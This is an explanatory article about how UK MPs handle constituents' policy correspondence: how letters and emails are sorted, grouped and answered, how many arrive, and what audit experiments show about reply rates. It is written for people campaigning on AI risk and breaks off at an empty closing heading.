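# Contacting UK MPs about policy: surgeries, letters and mass email campaigns, and what they mean for people raising AI risk

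## What can a constituent ask an MP to do about a policy?

The House of Commons, the elected chamber of the UK Parliament, has 650 Members of Parliament (MPs), each representing one area, called a constituency. Everyone who lives there is that MP's constituent, including people who voted for another candidate and people who cannot vote. The average MP has about 73,000 constituents, according to the House of Commons Library. Any of them may write to their MP or ask for a meeting, either to get help with a personal problem or to argue for a change in the law. Campaign groups encourage large numbers of people to argue for changes in the law, and groups worried about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now do the same.

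MPs largely decide for themselves how to respond to a request, so a constituent can always ask but cannot compel an answer or agreement. MPs have no statutory job description, according to UK Parliament's public guide *You and Your MP*, and the nearest thing to one is a code of conduct. The historian Andrew Blick, in an essay for IPSA, the body that sets MPs' pay and office budgets, notes that the code does not prescribe how MPs should serve their constituents. Blick traces the argument over an MP's role back to 1774, when Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol that an MP owed them judgement as well as hard work, and would betray them by giving up that judgement to their opinion. The government also leaves it to each MP to decide how to manage correspondence, according to a written answer from Alan Campbell, as Leader of the House of Commons, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Members*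 (2025).

### Why the MP has to be your own

By convention, MPs act only for their own constituents. Hansard (2004), the official record of debates, records a complaint by Ivan Henderson, the MP for Harwich, that another MP had visited the constituency, met a group of residents and then asked questions in the Commons about their local health services. The Speaker, who chairs the House, replied that unless the MPs concerned agree otherwise, "the interests of electors should be represented only by the constituency Member". The Speaker added that the chair could not always enforce this and left it to members' good sense.

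The convention restricts whom an MP acts for, but not the subjects they may raise. In the same exchange, the Speaker saw no problem with opposition health spokesmen asking about health authorities anywhere in the country. An MP with a known interest in AI can therefore speak about it on behalf of the whole country, but will usually forward a letter from someone who lives elsewhere to that person's own MP. w4mp's *Members and Constituency Etiquette*, guidance for MPs' staff last updated in 2012, advises them to do this and tell the writer, but says the "strict parliamentary protocol" people cite has no very clear definition. Practice used to be looser. An MP's account of the job from 1945, summarised in Lib Dem Voice's *Writing to an MP?*, includes dealing with letters from across the country, though it notes that some colleagues ignored them.

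MPs' offices ask for a name and address to check that the writer lives in the constituency. A campaign hoping to reach a particular MP therefore has to find supporters who live there. Members of the House of Lords, the unelected second chamber, have no constituencies, so anyone may write to any of them.

### Casework and policy correspondence

Casework is help an MP gives a constituent with a personal problem. For example, if a government department stops someone's disability benefit by mistake and won't explain why, they can ask their MP to find out. The MP can speak to officials or write to a minister without having an opinion about the benefits system.

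Suppose another constituent asks the MP to support a law requiring companies to submit their most powerful AI models for independent safety tests before release. This is policy correspondence, which asks for the MP's view or action on a public question. Unlike the first request, it requires the MP to have an opinion, which the MP may have to defend to party colleagues and to constituents who disagree. The House of Commons Library warns that MPs will not be able to support every cause. An MP who refuses this request has not neglected a constituent in the way that an MP who ignored the first would have.

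Some letters ask for both help with a personal case and a change in policy. For example, someone whose benefit claim was wrongly rejected by an automated system might want the decision reversed and a rule against such systems. It helps to separate the two requests because they require different work from the MP's office. The right person to contact also depends on which legislature is responsible. Someone in Scotland who is worried about the use of AI in local hospitals would probably do better to contact a Member of the Scottish Parliament, because health services there are devolved.

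### Ways of making contact

A constituent can send a letter to the House of Commons or to the MP's constituency office. An email reaches the same staff faster and costs nothing. A telephone call suits a quick question or a request for an appointment, according to UK Parliament's advice to the public.

Campaign groups also offer online tools that supply the MP's address and a template email, which many people send with few or no changes. The campaign group Best for Britain designed its tool to open the message in the sender's own email account, partly to make filtering harder for MPs' offices, according to its *Hey-MP.uk FAQs*. By contrast, WriteToThem, a free website run by the charity mySociety, finds a person's representatives from a postcode and provides a blank form. It blocks identical letters, according to its *Questions and answers*.

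Constituents usually meet their MP in person at a surgery, a session where the MP sees constituents one after another, normally in the constituency and by appointment. They can also request a separate meeting, either in the constituency or at Westminster. In a mass lobby, many constituents travel to Parliament on the same day to meet their own MPs about a single issue.

### What a backbencher can do in response

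Most MPs are backbenchers, meaning they are neither ministers nor opposition spokespeople. Their possible responses to a policy request range from ones that take a member of staff a few minutes to ones that can take the MP months.

Ministers have far fewer options. Collective responsibility, the rule that every minister must publicly support the government's agreed policy, prevents them from openly pressing the government to change course. Much the same restraint applies to whips, the MPs who organise their party's votes, and to parliamentary private secretaries, the MPs who assist ministers. The House of Commons Library notes that MPs under such restrictions may still raise constituents' concerns in private letters and meetings, so a constituent can ask for that. Deputy Speakers are in a similar position, and the Speaker reminded members in April 2026 that they have no opportunity to raise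 constituency issues in the Chamber (Hansard, *Speaker's Statement*).

The smallest request a constituent can make is for a reply. A substantive reply addresses the question and gives the constituent a written statement of the MP's position, which can be useful later, for instance if the MP's votes don't match it. A holding reply only acknowledges the message.

Forwarding the letter to a minister takes the MP little extra effort. WriteToThem tells its users that MPs will do this even when they disagree with the writer, and suggests asking an MP who does agree to add a note of support. The minister replies through the MP, and how long that takes depends on the department. According to the Cabinet Office's *Data on responses to correspondence from MPs and Peers in 2025* (2026), departments and agencies received 181,927 items and answered 71% within 20 working days. The Department for Science,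 Innovation and Technology, whose brief included AI, received 2,996 items and answered only 38% in that time, among the worst records of any large department. The national totals include casework as well as policy letters (immigration and border agencies alone received over a third of the items), so they are a poor guide to how quickly departments answer policy letters.

They also don't cover quality. Robin Watts drafted about 100 such replies as a civil servant. In *The correspondence system is adrift from its purpose* (2026), Watts describes a system that takes in very varied letters and sends out "a generic broadcast of the existing policy", which officials assemble from lines that others have already authorised. This is one critic's account. If it is typical, a letter with a minister's signature states government policy but is weak evidence that the minister has thought about the constituent's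 argument.

A constituent can also ask an MP to sign an Early Day Motion (EDM), a formal statement that MPs can sign to show support for a view or draw attention to a campaign (Holden Bates, 2026). According to w4mp's *Campaigning* guide, the House almost never debates EDMs, and nobody who tables one expects it to. UK Parliament states that no rule links the number of signatures to the chance of a debate. An EDM does produce a public list of the MPs who signed it. Ministers, whips and parliamentary private secretaries do not normally sign, because EDMs generally call on the government to do something.

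Some backbenchers also refuse to sign early day motions (EDMs). The MP Derek Twigg, in *Why I don't sign EDMs*, tells constituents that the motions have no effect and have become a "displacement activity" for more useful work, such as writing personally to a minister or tabling amendments. William Goodhind, in *MPs are Boycotting Early Day Motions*, reports that dissenting MPs have formed an unofficial boycott, and regrets that whole communities lose a means of advocacy as a result. Goodhind proposes capping the number of EDMs and reforming the procedure. Both may be right, since a signature doesn't change policy by itself but is still a commitment that a campaign can point to. An open letter works the same way outside Parliament's procedures. The organisers publish the names, and no official has to respond.

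A written question obliges the government to respond. The MP submits it to a department, a minister answers in writing, and Parliament publishes both. Answers can come quickly. Campbell's answer about MPs' correspondence appeared a week after the question. A question works best when it is specific, such as whether the government has assessed a particular risk or when it will publish a promised bill. Even an evasive answer goes on the public record, unlike a forwarded letter. An MP who is a minister does not table written questions, because they would be questioning their own government.

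An MP who speaks in a debate puts the argument in Hansard under their own name, with a minister present to reply. This takes preparation and, usually, hours in the Chamber. Backbenchers can also apply for a debate of their own. An MP who is a minister speaks for the government in debates, so cannot put a constituent's case against it.

An MP can try to change the text of a law by tabling an amendment to a bill or signing a colleague's amendment. This is possible only when a bill on a sufficiently close subject is before Parliament. Most amendments that the government opposes fail, but a well-supported one may force a vote or draw a promise from a minister who wants to avoid one. Ministers table amendments only on the government's behalf.

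The most demanding thing a constituent can ask for is a private member's bill, a proposed law from an MP or peer who is not a minister. The Institute for Government, a think tank, distinguishes three kinds in the Commons. At the start of each session, a lottery gives 20 MPs the right to introduce a ballot bill. Under the ten minute rule, an MP makes a short speech asking the House for permission to introduce a bill. An MP can also introduce a presentation bill without a speech. Time is the main obstacle. The Commons sets aside thirteen Fridays a session for these bills, about 65 hours, according to the Hansard Society (2019), and UK Parliament notes that ballot bills have priority.

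PoliticsHome reports that 395 MPs entered the 2019 ballot for 20 places, and that in most sessions between 1997 and 2015 only 3% to 6% of private members' bills became law. Seven of the 20 ballot bills succeeded in the 2019–21 session, and no other private members' bills did. A constituent's request for a bill is therefore most likely to lead to a new law if it reaches an MP who has just come high in the ballot, since that MP is looking for a subject and has a fair chance of passing a modest bill. Any other MP can introduce a bill to attract some attention, but it will almost certainly run out of time.

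MPs also differ in how they usually work, so a request that is routine for one backbencher may be quite out of character for another. The Hansard Society's *What roles do backbench MPs play?* sorted backbenchers by their activity in Parliament and found that the largest group, nearly a quarter, were loyal to their party and focused on their constituencies. These MPs tended to table fewer written questions than their colleagues and were the least likely to rebel.

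### From letters to email

MPs used to hear from the public far less than they do now. In the 1950s and 1960s they each received a dozen or so letters a week, according to The House's *This is a democratic crisis*, an article about research by the think tank Demos. That fits the total Blick cites in the IPSA essay for 1964, when the Commons received 10,000 letters a week, or about 16 for each MP. By 1997 it received 40,000 a week, or about 60 for each MP. Blick gives several reasons for the growth. The expanding public sector gave people more to raise with their MPs, deference declined, and as voters became less attached to parties, MPs had more reason to build a personal following.

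Other estimates for the earlier period are much higher. *Communicating with the Public More Effectively* (Soo, Weinberg and Dommett, 2020) puts the annual figure for the 1950s to the 1980s at about 26,000 letters per MP, or 500 a week, some thirty times what the 1964 total allows. A press release from the University of Exeter's *From telegrams to Twitter* (2022) project reports that individual MPs received 1,500 to 2,000 letters a week between the wars, but the project studied the papers of 24 political leaders, whose post was hardly typical. The lower figures are easier to believe for an ordinary MP. Mark Pack's *How leaflets used to look* reproduces a 1964 election leaflet in which the MP for Rugby, evidently expecting to impress voters, says he had written 15,000 letters in five years, or just under 60 a week.

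Post to Westminster peaked early this century. Almost five million items arrived in 2005, according to The House's *The Professor Will See You Now* (2026). That fell to just over 1.2 million by 2019 and is now below a million a year. Email took over from post, and by 2018 some offices were handling up to a thousand calls and emails a week.

According to the column in The House, few studies of MPs' post and casework have followed two older landmarks, Frances Morrell's 1977 study of postbags and Richard Rawlings' detailed 1990 analysis of casework. *The Management of British MPs' Postbags and Politician-Voter Relations in the Democratic Age* (2026), an article by the historians Kit Kowol and Richard Toye in *The Historical Journal*, is a recent exception. It examines surviving archives of MPs' post and grew out of the Exeter project, which set out to learn who wrote to politicians and when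 politicians were likely to reply. Today, individual offices can usually count their own cases, but Parliament treats MPs rather like 650 small businesses, as PoliticsHome put it in February 2026, and there are no reliable figures for the Commons as a whole.

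## What happens to a policy email once it reaches an MP's office?

Accounts by MPs and their staff describe much the same steps for handling a policy email. The office acknowledges the email, checks where the sender lives, separates policy messages from casework and groups similar messages. Someone then drafts a reply and gets the MP's approval if necessary, and the office sends it and keeps a record. There is no standard procedure, however, and each MP hires their own staff, chooses their own software and decides how much of the mail to read personally.

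Few researchers have looked closely at how MPs' offices work. For *Democracy on default settings* (2026), a report for the think tank Demos, Hannah O'Rourke and Edward Saperia interviewed and surveyed parliamentary staff and observed them at work. Their research came out of a year-long project that also produced Campaign Lab's *MP Office Onboarding Manual* (2024), a guide for newly elected MPs and their teams. O'Rourke had previously worked for MPs as a caseworker and parliamentary assistant.

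In the survey, 46% of staff said they had no clear targets or goals, and 30% received no feedback on their performance. "There are no systems or processes, we just respond as best we can," one of them said. *There is a hidden crisis inside MPs’ offices*, a summary in The House by the survey's authors, gives these percentages without the number of people surveyed. The responses are therefore good evidence that some offices work like this, but weaker evidence of how many do.

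### The staff

Just over 3,500 people worked for MPs in 2023, and most MPs employed three to five, according to *Recognising the role played by MPs' staff*, an essay for IPSA by the anthropologist Emma Crewe. About 39% of the staff did casework, 34% research and policy, and 26% administration. A typical office therefore has only one or two people whose main job is policy, and they also prepare the MP for debates and committee inquiries. Staff often help each other out, so a caseworker may well answer a policy email. Whoever answers it probably works in the constituency rather than at Westminster. Crewe reports that 68% of MPs had most of their staff in the constituency and another 11% had all of them there.

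Charlotte Nichols, a Labour MP, said in PoliticsHome's *MPs Are Divided Over Whether They Should Use AI* that MPs' offices need twice the staff they have. Yet 68% of MPs left more than £20,000 of their staffing budget unspent in 2022–23, according to an article in LabourList, a Labour-supporting news site, about O'Rourke and Saperia's research. The lowest salary that IPSA allowed in 2024–25 was £22,402, so an underspend of that size would pay for roughly one junior employee, which would make a real difference to an office of four but wouldn't double its staff.

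### Arrival and sorting

The first response is usually an automatic holding reply, which doesn't show that anyone has read the message. The professor who writes a political science column for The House is confident that almost every MP now sends one, although only 63% did in a 2018–19 experiment.

The office then checks that the writer is a constituent. w4mp's *Everyday Tasks*, a 2003 guide for MPs' staff, lists "Is this your constituent?" as the first sorting question, followed by whether the office should respond to every request and whether the matter is one for the MP at all. In *Casework*, the MP for Buckingham and Bletchley warns that people who leave out their full name, address or telephone number will not get a response. Messages sent through WriteToThem are easy to recognise because the subject line reads "Letter from your constituent" and gives the sender's name, according to mySociety's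 *WriteToThem for MPs*.

Software can do part of this check. In *The #1 constituent and casework management solution*, CaseworkerMP advertises its program, which MPs' offices use, as able to match incoming emails to the electoral roll automatically. People who live in a constituency but aren't registered to vote presumably wouldn't be matched, so they have a particular reason to give their full address.

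Sorting messages was close to a full-time job for one person in the office of Derek Thomas, the Conservative MP for St Ives until 2024, according to Andrew Watts, who worked there (*Inside an MP's inbox*, 2024). The sorter couldn't skip even the strangest messages, because a regular caller with far-fetched stories might also mention that she had not been given her medication, and then somebody had to ring the hospital.

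MPs' offices generally deal first with people who need urgent help. Alice Lilly's *Casework Crisis*, an article for The House based on conversations with MPs and staff, found that policy and campaign messages tend to make up more of the inbox than casework but usually take less work. A policy email normally needs one reply, while one constituent's problem can lead to several chains of emails, calls and meetings involving a council, a hospital trust or a government department.

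mySociety's *New report* (2025) analysed messages sent through WriteToThem. Casework was mainly about housing, local services, health and anti-social behaviour, while campaigning messages were mostly about Gaza, climate policy and digital identity cards. mySociety cautions that these messages are only a portion of MPs' mail and may not be representative. WriteToThem blocks identical letters, so the analysis must miss most of the big template campaigns.

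Offices differ in where they draw the line between the two piles and in the words they use for it. Some call policy correspondence "policy casework". One interviewee told O'Rourke and Saperia that their office kept a policy casework spreadsheet, in which a row turned green when someone had dealt with it. Other offices rely on elaborate email folders and shared inbox rules, or on several WhatsApp groups at once. MPs have bought more than 275 software tools since 2019, and in 2022–23 they advertised jobs under 89 titles.

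### Grouping similar messages

When many constituents write about the same subject, the office usually prepares one reply for all of them. CaseworkerMP sells software for this. Its *Features in Detail* advertises "bulk case creation" that can handle hundreds of campaign emails in seconds, and its illustrations show a menu of stored replies, including one named "Policy Reply #3". The program fills in each person's name and sends the same text to everyone. These are the vendor's claims about what the software can do, and O'Rourke and Saperia found staff who still did this work by hand.

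A constituent may not receive even a standard reply by email. Several Conservatives who have since left the Commons posted their answers online. Because of the volume of campaign emails, Tim Loughton normally published a generic reply to identical emails on his website instead of writing to each sender, and Pauline Latham stopped guaranteeing individual replies. Ben Bradley kept a collection of responses to the most common campaign letters. Someone who takes part in a campaign and hears nothing may therefore not have been ignored, as the reply may be on the MP's website.

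### Drafting, approval and record

Who writes the reply varies between MPs. Mike Reader, the Labour MP for Northampton South, employs caseworkers who answer policy and campaign queries as well as complex personal cases, and he helps when they have too many emails to handle. In The House's *I use AI as an MP*, Reader says that some MPs' staff draft every email and send it as though the MP had written it. He has also heard of Conservative MPs who refuse to answer emails, claiming that data protection law prevents it, and reply only to letters, by post. This is hearsay from a political opponent, but nothing would stop an MP from doing it.

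Lilly found that some MPs try to write individual responses to specific policy questions, though not to mass campaigns. Lizzi Collinge, the Labour MP for Morecambe and Lunesdale, said that writing them helped in thinking through an issue but took time. Constituents sometimes assume that a reply written specifically for them is a stock one.

Other replies start from a "line to take", an agreed statement of what the MP or party thinks. Crewe notes that parties supply research to all their MPs. Soo spent 15 months observing MPs in their constituencies for a doctoral thesis, *MPs on Standby* (2017), which describes one MP looking for such a line. A constituent had asked for help to get homeopathic treatment, and the MP told a caseworker to find out the positions of the party and the National Health Service on homeopathy. The MP then agreed to write to the health authorities, but without recommending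 the treatment. This was a personal case raised at a surgery, so it shows only that staff look up party positions. It is unknown how many policy replies consist mainly of party text.

If the MP forwards the email to a minister, civil servants draft the answer. In an article for the technology consultancy Public Digital (2026), a former official recalls that their department used its intranet to celebrate faster replies and was experimenting with AI to speed up drafting.

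Staff told O'Rourke and Saperia that it was difficult to get MPs to sign off outgoing work, which can delay it. MPs have to be in the Commons from Monday to Thursday evening, as a member of staff points out in an essay for IPSA, while most of their employees are in the constituency. In the interview *Where the Pacing Problem Becomes Visible*, Saperia describes MPs who hire people, ask them to keep things under control and check in occasionally.

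An MP's office can presumably answer an email on a familiar subject with a stored reply that the MP approved months ago. If the office has no position on the subject, as may well be true of AI risk, somebody has to ask the MP for one. The constituent will probably wait longer for a reply, but the MP is more likely to have considered the question.

Finally, the office records what it has done. w4mp's *Introduction to Casework* advises staff to record every topic a constituent raises under that constituent's name. How useful the record is later depends on the staff who keep it, and turnover is high. Only 36% of the staff whom MPs employed in February 2020 were still in post in February 2024, even though there was no general election in between. *Democracy on default settings* also finds that offices store and share information poorly. A constituent who writes again a year later would be wise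 to include the earlier exchange.

### How long a reply takes

A few MPs publish response targets, which show what mail their offices deal with first. Tracy Gilbert, a Labour MP whose office receives over 400 emails a week from constituents, aims to respond on the same day to critical matters such as child protection, a risk of homelessness or a sudden stop in benefit payments. Her target is 10 days for individual emails and 28 days for campaign emails and requests for her views. Bulk correspondence may take longer. An email asking for her opinion therefore seems to fall into the 28-day group, even if the constituent wrote it themselves.

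The MP for Buckingham and Bletchley similarly puts individual casework ahead of policy, allowing 10 working days for casework and 25 for policy. In May 2025 the office added that replies would probably take longer because it was receiving so many policy messages. Constituents who send template emails can expect a standardised response, and a delay when many arrive together.

These are targets, and neither office publishes figures on how often it meets them. Nichols told Lilly that she can have 400 outstanding emails at any one time, which is roughly one week's mail if her office receives about as many emails as Gilbert's.

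### Why the figures for volume conflict

MPs and their staff give very different figures for how much mail they receive. Some are shown below, converted to weekly rates. The figures for Dearden, Morgan and Evans come from social media posts that Lilly collected. Terry Jermy, the Labour MP for South West Norfolk, gave his in The House's *MPs need more expert caseworkers to meet rising demands*.

| Source | What the figure counts | Figure given | Roughly per week |
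|---|---|---|---|
| Luke Evans, Conservative | Enquiries dealt with, 2019 to early 2025 | Over 32,500 in 1,900 days | 120 |
| A Conservative MP interviewed by Soo in 2016 | Letters and emails to process | 300 a week | 300 |
| Kate Dearden, Labour | Emails answered in 2025 | 16,764 | 320 |
| Tracy Gilbert, Labour | Emails from constituents | Over 400 a week | 400 |
| Stephen Morgan, Labour | Enquiries answered in 2025 | 21,142 | 410 |
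| Staff member of a Labour MP, quoted by Lilly | Emails received | Up to about 2,000 a month | 460 |
| Mike Reader, Labour | Emails received | Over 500 a week | 500 |
| Terry Jermy, Labour | Emails that most MPs receive | Well over 200 a day | 1,000 or more |

The MPs' figures differ largely because they count different things. Gilbert's figure covers only emails from constituents, but MPs also receive emails from lobbyists, charities, colleagues and people outside the constituency. Dearden and Morgan counted only what they answered. An "enquiry" may take several emails to resolve, which could explain why Evans's figure is so low.

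A "case" is even harder to interpret. Dearden reported resolving 8,925 cases in 2025, and Morgan reported handling 11,000. If an office's software opens a case for every campaign email, and the office calls its policy mail "policy casework", the total could include thousands of messages from people with no personal problem. MPs also publish these figures to show constituents how hard they work, so they have little reason to define a case narrowly.

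Differences between constituencies and between MPs explain some of the rest. Even so, Jermy's claim about most MPs is hard to reconcile with Reader's figure, which is half as large even though it comes from an MP who was also complaining about the volume. An ordinary backbencher probably receives about 400 to 500 emails a week that somebody has to deal with, and perhaps twice that counting everything in the inbox.

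No central count shows what happens to these emails. In 2019 an MP asked how much it had cost MPs' offices to answer emails generated by 38 Degrees, a group that organises mass online campaigns, and by similar websites. IPSA replied that it held no information on the cost of particular staff activities, according to the answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament.

It is clearer that the workload of MPs' offices has grown than how large it is now. The staff member in Lilly's article remembered another Labour MP's office receiving about 1,000 emails a month in the late 2010s, half of what her current office can receive. Ben Lake, the Plaid Cymru MP for Ceredigion Preseli, opened about 40 new cases a month when first elected in 2017 and now opens 150. The summer lull, when offices used to catch up, has largely disappeared.

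Paper post adds little to these totals. Parliament received 828,242 items of post in 2025, about a quarter of which went to the House of Lords (McLoughlin 2026, *Parliamentary Estate*, a written answer). The rest comes to about 18 items a week for each MP, which is close to the 1964 figure but excludes post sent to constituency offices.

### Do offices count campaign emails?

Campaign groups often tell supporters that MPs notice how many emails they receive. In *What if my MP doesn’t reply*, Best for Britain says it knows from speaking to MPs that they note the number of emails on a subject, even when they don't answer them all, and that the volume influences them. It also says a generic reply can be a good sign, because it probably means the MP has received too many messages to answer individually. The group relies on people continuing to send emails, and it doesn't name the MPs or say what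 they do with the numbers.

In *What Makes a Good Parliamentary Campaign Email?* (2016 or earlier), Jonathan Harper, a former parliamentary assistant, asked staff from several parties what made a campaign email effective. A Liberal Democrat assistant told Harper that six hundred identical emails about fracking "send a clear message", so that office evidently had some idea of the number. But Harper also concluded that staff in effect treat a group of identical messages as a single item. Both can be true if staff write one reply and remember roughly how many people it went to.

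An office that follows w4mp's advice to record each topic against a constituent's name can look up how many people have written about it, and CaseworkerMP's program charts trends. According to Crewe, staff also regularly tell MPs about the requests for help they have dealt with. However, none of these sources describes anyone giving an MP a regular tally of campaign emails, and O'Rourke and Saperia found that few offices systematically analyse the information they hold.

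An MP probably hears about a large campaign when staff need an agreed reply to it, and learns exactly how many people have written only by asking. The MP might never hear about a small campaign that staff can answer with a stored reply. Organisers who want an MP to know that 60 constituents have written should therefore tell the MP themselves.

Many MPs also doubt that their inboxes reflect what their constituents think. Demos spoke to MPs from across the political spectrum for an earlier report, *A Two-Way Street*. It wrote in The House that they repeatedly said it was hard to reach anyone beyond the "usual suspects", by which they meant local activists, tireless petitioners and people who write all the time. These were MPs' impressions, and Demos did not check them against a count of who had written. But they suggest that some MPs give less weight to a full inbox because they think the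 emails come from these same people.

Demos proposes that MPs recruit a group of constituents who wouldn't otherwise get in touch, paying them if necessary. The group would meet several times and agree a plan of action with the MP. Demos was still inviting MPs to help pilot the idea when it published the report.

### AI in MPs' offices

Some MPs already use AI to draft replies. In summer 2025, a train passenger photographed Reader's screen while the MP was using ChatGPT to refine a reply to a constituent, and sent the pictures to national newspapers. Reader defended the practice, saying the office had given the tool the MP's policies, priorities and red lines so that first drafts would reflect them, and that a person always checked and edited the result. Reader also said the system was closed, so no data went back into the underlying model.

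An AI-drafted reply to a policy email could be better than a stored one, since an AI model can address the email's particular points with almost no extra effort. The reply would still set out a position that the MP already held. A reply that engages closely with a constituent's argument has therefore become weaker evidence that the MP has thought about it.

Other MPs told PoliticsHome that they disagreed with Reader. Ben Obese-Jecty, a Conservative, considered it unacceptable to use ChatGPT for any constituency correspondence. Nichols worried about where sensitive information would go, and thought that checking everything an AI model produced "sounds like more work, not less". Noah Law, a Labour MP, used AI for research but found that checking its output could make a task slower. Jermy argues that MPs need more expert caseworkers, not "AI bots", and gives the example of families who have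 to fight for support for a disabled child. His argument is strong for casework but much weaker for an email asking whether the MP supports a bill, since that constituent needs an honest answer more than sympathy.

It isn't clear how many offices use AI. Reader said that many MPs used tools like ChatGPT every day, while LabourList reported in early 2026 that only seven had claimed expenses for any AI product. More than seven almost certainly use AI, since free versions and subscriptions that MPs pay for themselves would not appear in their claims.

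Parliament has run a trial of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, for tasks such as summarising reports and correspondence. Hansard's *Technology* (2025) records that Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP, complained in the Commons in November 2025 that Copilot kept offering to write emails to constituents, which she did not want, but did not help her manage an inbox "flooded with lobbyist spam and by Russian and Chinese bots". Nick Smith, answering for the commission that runs the House, said that Onwurah had "a fair beef". He said that unwanted email was a known problem with no easy solution, and that tests suggested Copilot was unlikely to provide one, although other technology might now exist.

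CaseworkerMP already advertises a feature that picks out names and postal addresses from emails, then summarises, categorises and tags each message. If it works as described, an office could separate constituents' emails from lobbyists' and sort policy emails by subject before anyone reads them. The need for such tools may grow, because AI makes it easier to write to an MP. Robin Watts, a former civil servant, expects that AI could increase the number of letters that MPs send on to ministers, many of which begin with a constituent.

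## How often do MPs answer policy questions, and whom do they answer?

MPs do not publish how many policy emails they answer, so the best evidence comes from experiments in which political scientists had emails sent to MPs and counted the replies. In the only one that used real constituents, MPs gave a substantive reply less than half the time, and they treated people who disagreed with the MP's party much like people who agreed.

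### How an audit study works

In an audit study, researchers send similar messages to many people in positions of power, vary one feature at random and compare the replies. The method is common in research on hiring discrimination. *Measuring MPs' Responsiveness* (Campbell and Bolet, 2021) cites a 2009 study for the Department for Work and Pensions, in which researchers applied for advertised jobs in the names of three fictitious candidates. Employers responded to 10.7% of the applications with white-sounding names and 6.2% of those with names that suggested an ethnic minority background.

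If MPs answer more emails from lawyers than from cleaners when nothing else differs, the sender's occupation must explain the difference. The overall reply rate is harder to interpret because it depends on what the researchers asked, when they asked it and what they counted as a reply. It also doesn't show who read the email, since staff often answer in the MP's name.

### The experiment with real constituents

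Most audit studies use messages from invented people. *Advantages, Challenges and Limitations of Audit Experiments with Constituents* (Bischof, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) describes a UK study that used real constituents. The researchers needed pairs of people who lived in the same constituency, disagreed about a policy and were both willing to write to their MP. No survey company could supply such pairs, so the researchers paid student "ambassadors" to find them. Ambassadors earned £2 for each survey a recruit completed, whether or not the recruit agreed to write. Students' opinions were more alike than the researchers had expected, so the ambassadors also approached family and friends in their home towns.

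In 2018–19, the researchers sent 624 emails on behalf of 291 volunteers to 102 MPs, of whom 52 were Labour and 47 Conservative. The emails covered nine issues, including Brexit, student finance and immigration. The researchers prepared standard texts, showed them to volunteers who held the opinions expressed and, with their permission, sent them from email accounts set up for the purpose. They spread the emails over a month so that MPs' offices would not notice the experiment. Although the texts were standard, each one looked to the MP's office like a short email from one person.

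Every email included the volunteer's home address, but many offices still first sent an automatic message saying they would reply once they had checked the address. In a small trial beforehand, about 10% of MPs had answered by post, so the researchers asked volunteers to photograph any letters they received.

The House reports that 63% of MPs sent holding replies and 46% sent substantive ones. These are presumably percentages of emails, since each MP received between two and ten. If 46% is instead the share of MPs who answered at least one email, a constituent's chance of a substantive reply was lower. The margin of error for 624 emails is probably between about 4 and 10 percentage points either way. It would be about 4 points if each reply were independent of the others, and about 10 if each MP answered either every email or none.

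The researchers could only write to MPs for whom they had found suitable volunteers, so the 102 MPs were not a random sample. Two general elections have since replaced many MPs. The rate today could be lower because MPs' offices now receive more email, or higher because software makes it easy to send a stored reply.

The columnist in The House had expected more than 46% and suggests two explanations. MPs may feel less obliged to answer a question about policy than a request for help, or they may have assumed that such short emails came from a campaign group.

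### Do MPs favour people who agree with them?

The experiment mainly tested whether MPs favour constituents who agree with their party's policy. *Seeking the Personal Vote*, an early outline by Nanou, Bischof and colleagues, predicted that MPs would reconcile their own position with their party's by either claiming credit personally or shifting blame to the party leadership. *When Legislators Do Not Differentiate*, which reported the results in 2026, set out a more specific theory. Because MPs want votes, they should reply more often to constituents who agree with the party, and those replies should say more about the MP and less about the party.

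The researchers found little evidence of either. MPs were about as likely to reply to people who agreed with them as to people who didn't and, if anything, slightly less likely. MPs who had rebelled against their party on an issue replied about as often as loyal ones, and the safety of an MP's seat made no apparent difference. American studies, by contrast, have found that legislators favour people who agree with them.

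An experiment of this size could easily miss a difference of 5 percentage points, though it would probably have detected one of 15 or 20. A constituent who opposes the government's AI policy therefore has no reason to expect a government MP to ignore their email on those grounds. But AI was not among the issues The House mentions, and MPs had well-rehearsed positions on Brexit and immigration. MPs might all reply less often about a subject on which their party has no agreed line.

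### Requests for help get more replies

In two other experiments, researchers asked MPs for help and got much higher reply rates. Habel and Birch (2019), in *A Field Experiment on the Effects of Ethnicity and Socioeconomic Status*, emailed MPs about a problem, presenting the writer as an accountant or a builder and varying the writer's apparent ethnicity. They found that MPs were responsive and helpful, more so than politicians in earlier studies, but how efficiently MPs responded depended on the writer's occupation and ethnicity.

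The political scientist Rebecca McKee emailed MPs about registering to vote, using either a conventionally white surname or a common Nigerian one. The Voice, a newspaper for Black British readers, reported that MPs answered 211 emails with the white surname and 203 with the Nigerian one, a gap that could easily be due to chance. It also reported that 53.3% of Conservative MPs replied to the white surname and just over 46% to the Nigerian one. These percentages probably show how the Conservatives' replies were divided between the two names, because they add up to about 100% and MPs as a whole answered 89% of the emails. HuffPost's *Tory MPs 'Less Likely' To Help Black People Register To Vote* reports that McKee wrote only to MPs in constituencies where ethnic minorities made up at least 2.5% of the population, and found that ethnic minority MPs were no more likely than others to answer the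 Nigerian name.

Campbell and Bolet asked MPs about policy instead. In November and December 2020, they sent every MP they could reach two short emails from fictitious constituents. Each writer, a cleaner or a lawyer, was worried about the effects of the Covid-19 pandemic and asked what the MP and the party would do about it. The table compares the four experiments.

| Experiment | What the email asked for | Who the writers were | Result |
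|---|---|---|---|
| Habel and Birch | Help with a problem | Fictitious accountants and builders | 91% replied |
| McKee | Help with registering to vote | Fictitious people with white or Nigerian surnames | 89% replied |
| Campbell and Bolet | The MP's and party's plans for the pandemic | Fictitious cleaners and lawyers, who gave no address | 74% replied, 21% substantively |
| Bischof and colleagues | A response to an opinion on one of nine policy issues | Real constituents, who gave their address | 46% replied substantively |

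The 91% response rate for casework can't be compared directly with the 46% for policy correspondence, because the first counts any response and the second counts only substantive ones. A fairer comparison is between the two requests for help and the pandemic emails, which shows a gap of about 15 points. Bolet and Campbell, in *Does (Non-)Localness Affect MPs’ Levels of Responsiveness?*, a 2024 article about the same pandemic emails, think the emails' subject may explain the gap. They cite a 2012 experiment which found that legislators would rather discuss services than policy with their constituents.

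That experiment was American, however, and another possible explanation is that MPs' offices were unusually busy during the pandemic. One MP said her office's workload had more than tripled. To measure the difference properly, researchers would have to randomly assign the two kinds of request among the same MPs in the same weeks, which none of these four experiments did. The response targets that some MPs publish put casework first, so the difference is probably real, but nobody knows how large it is.

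### What counts as a reply?

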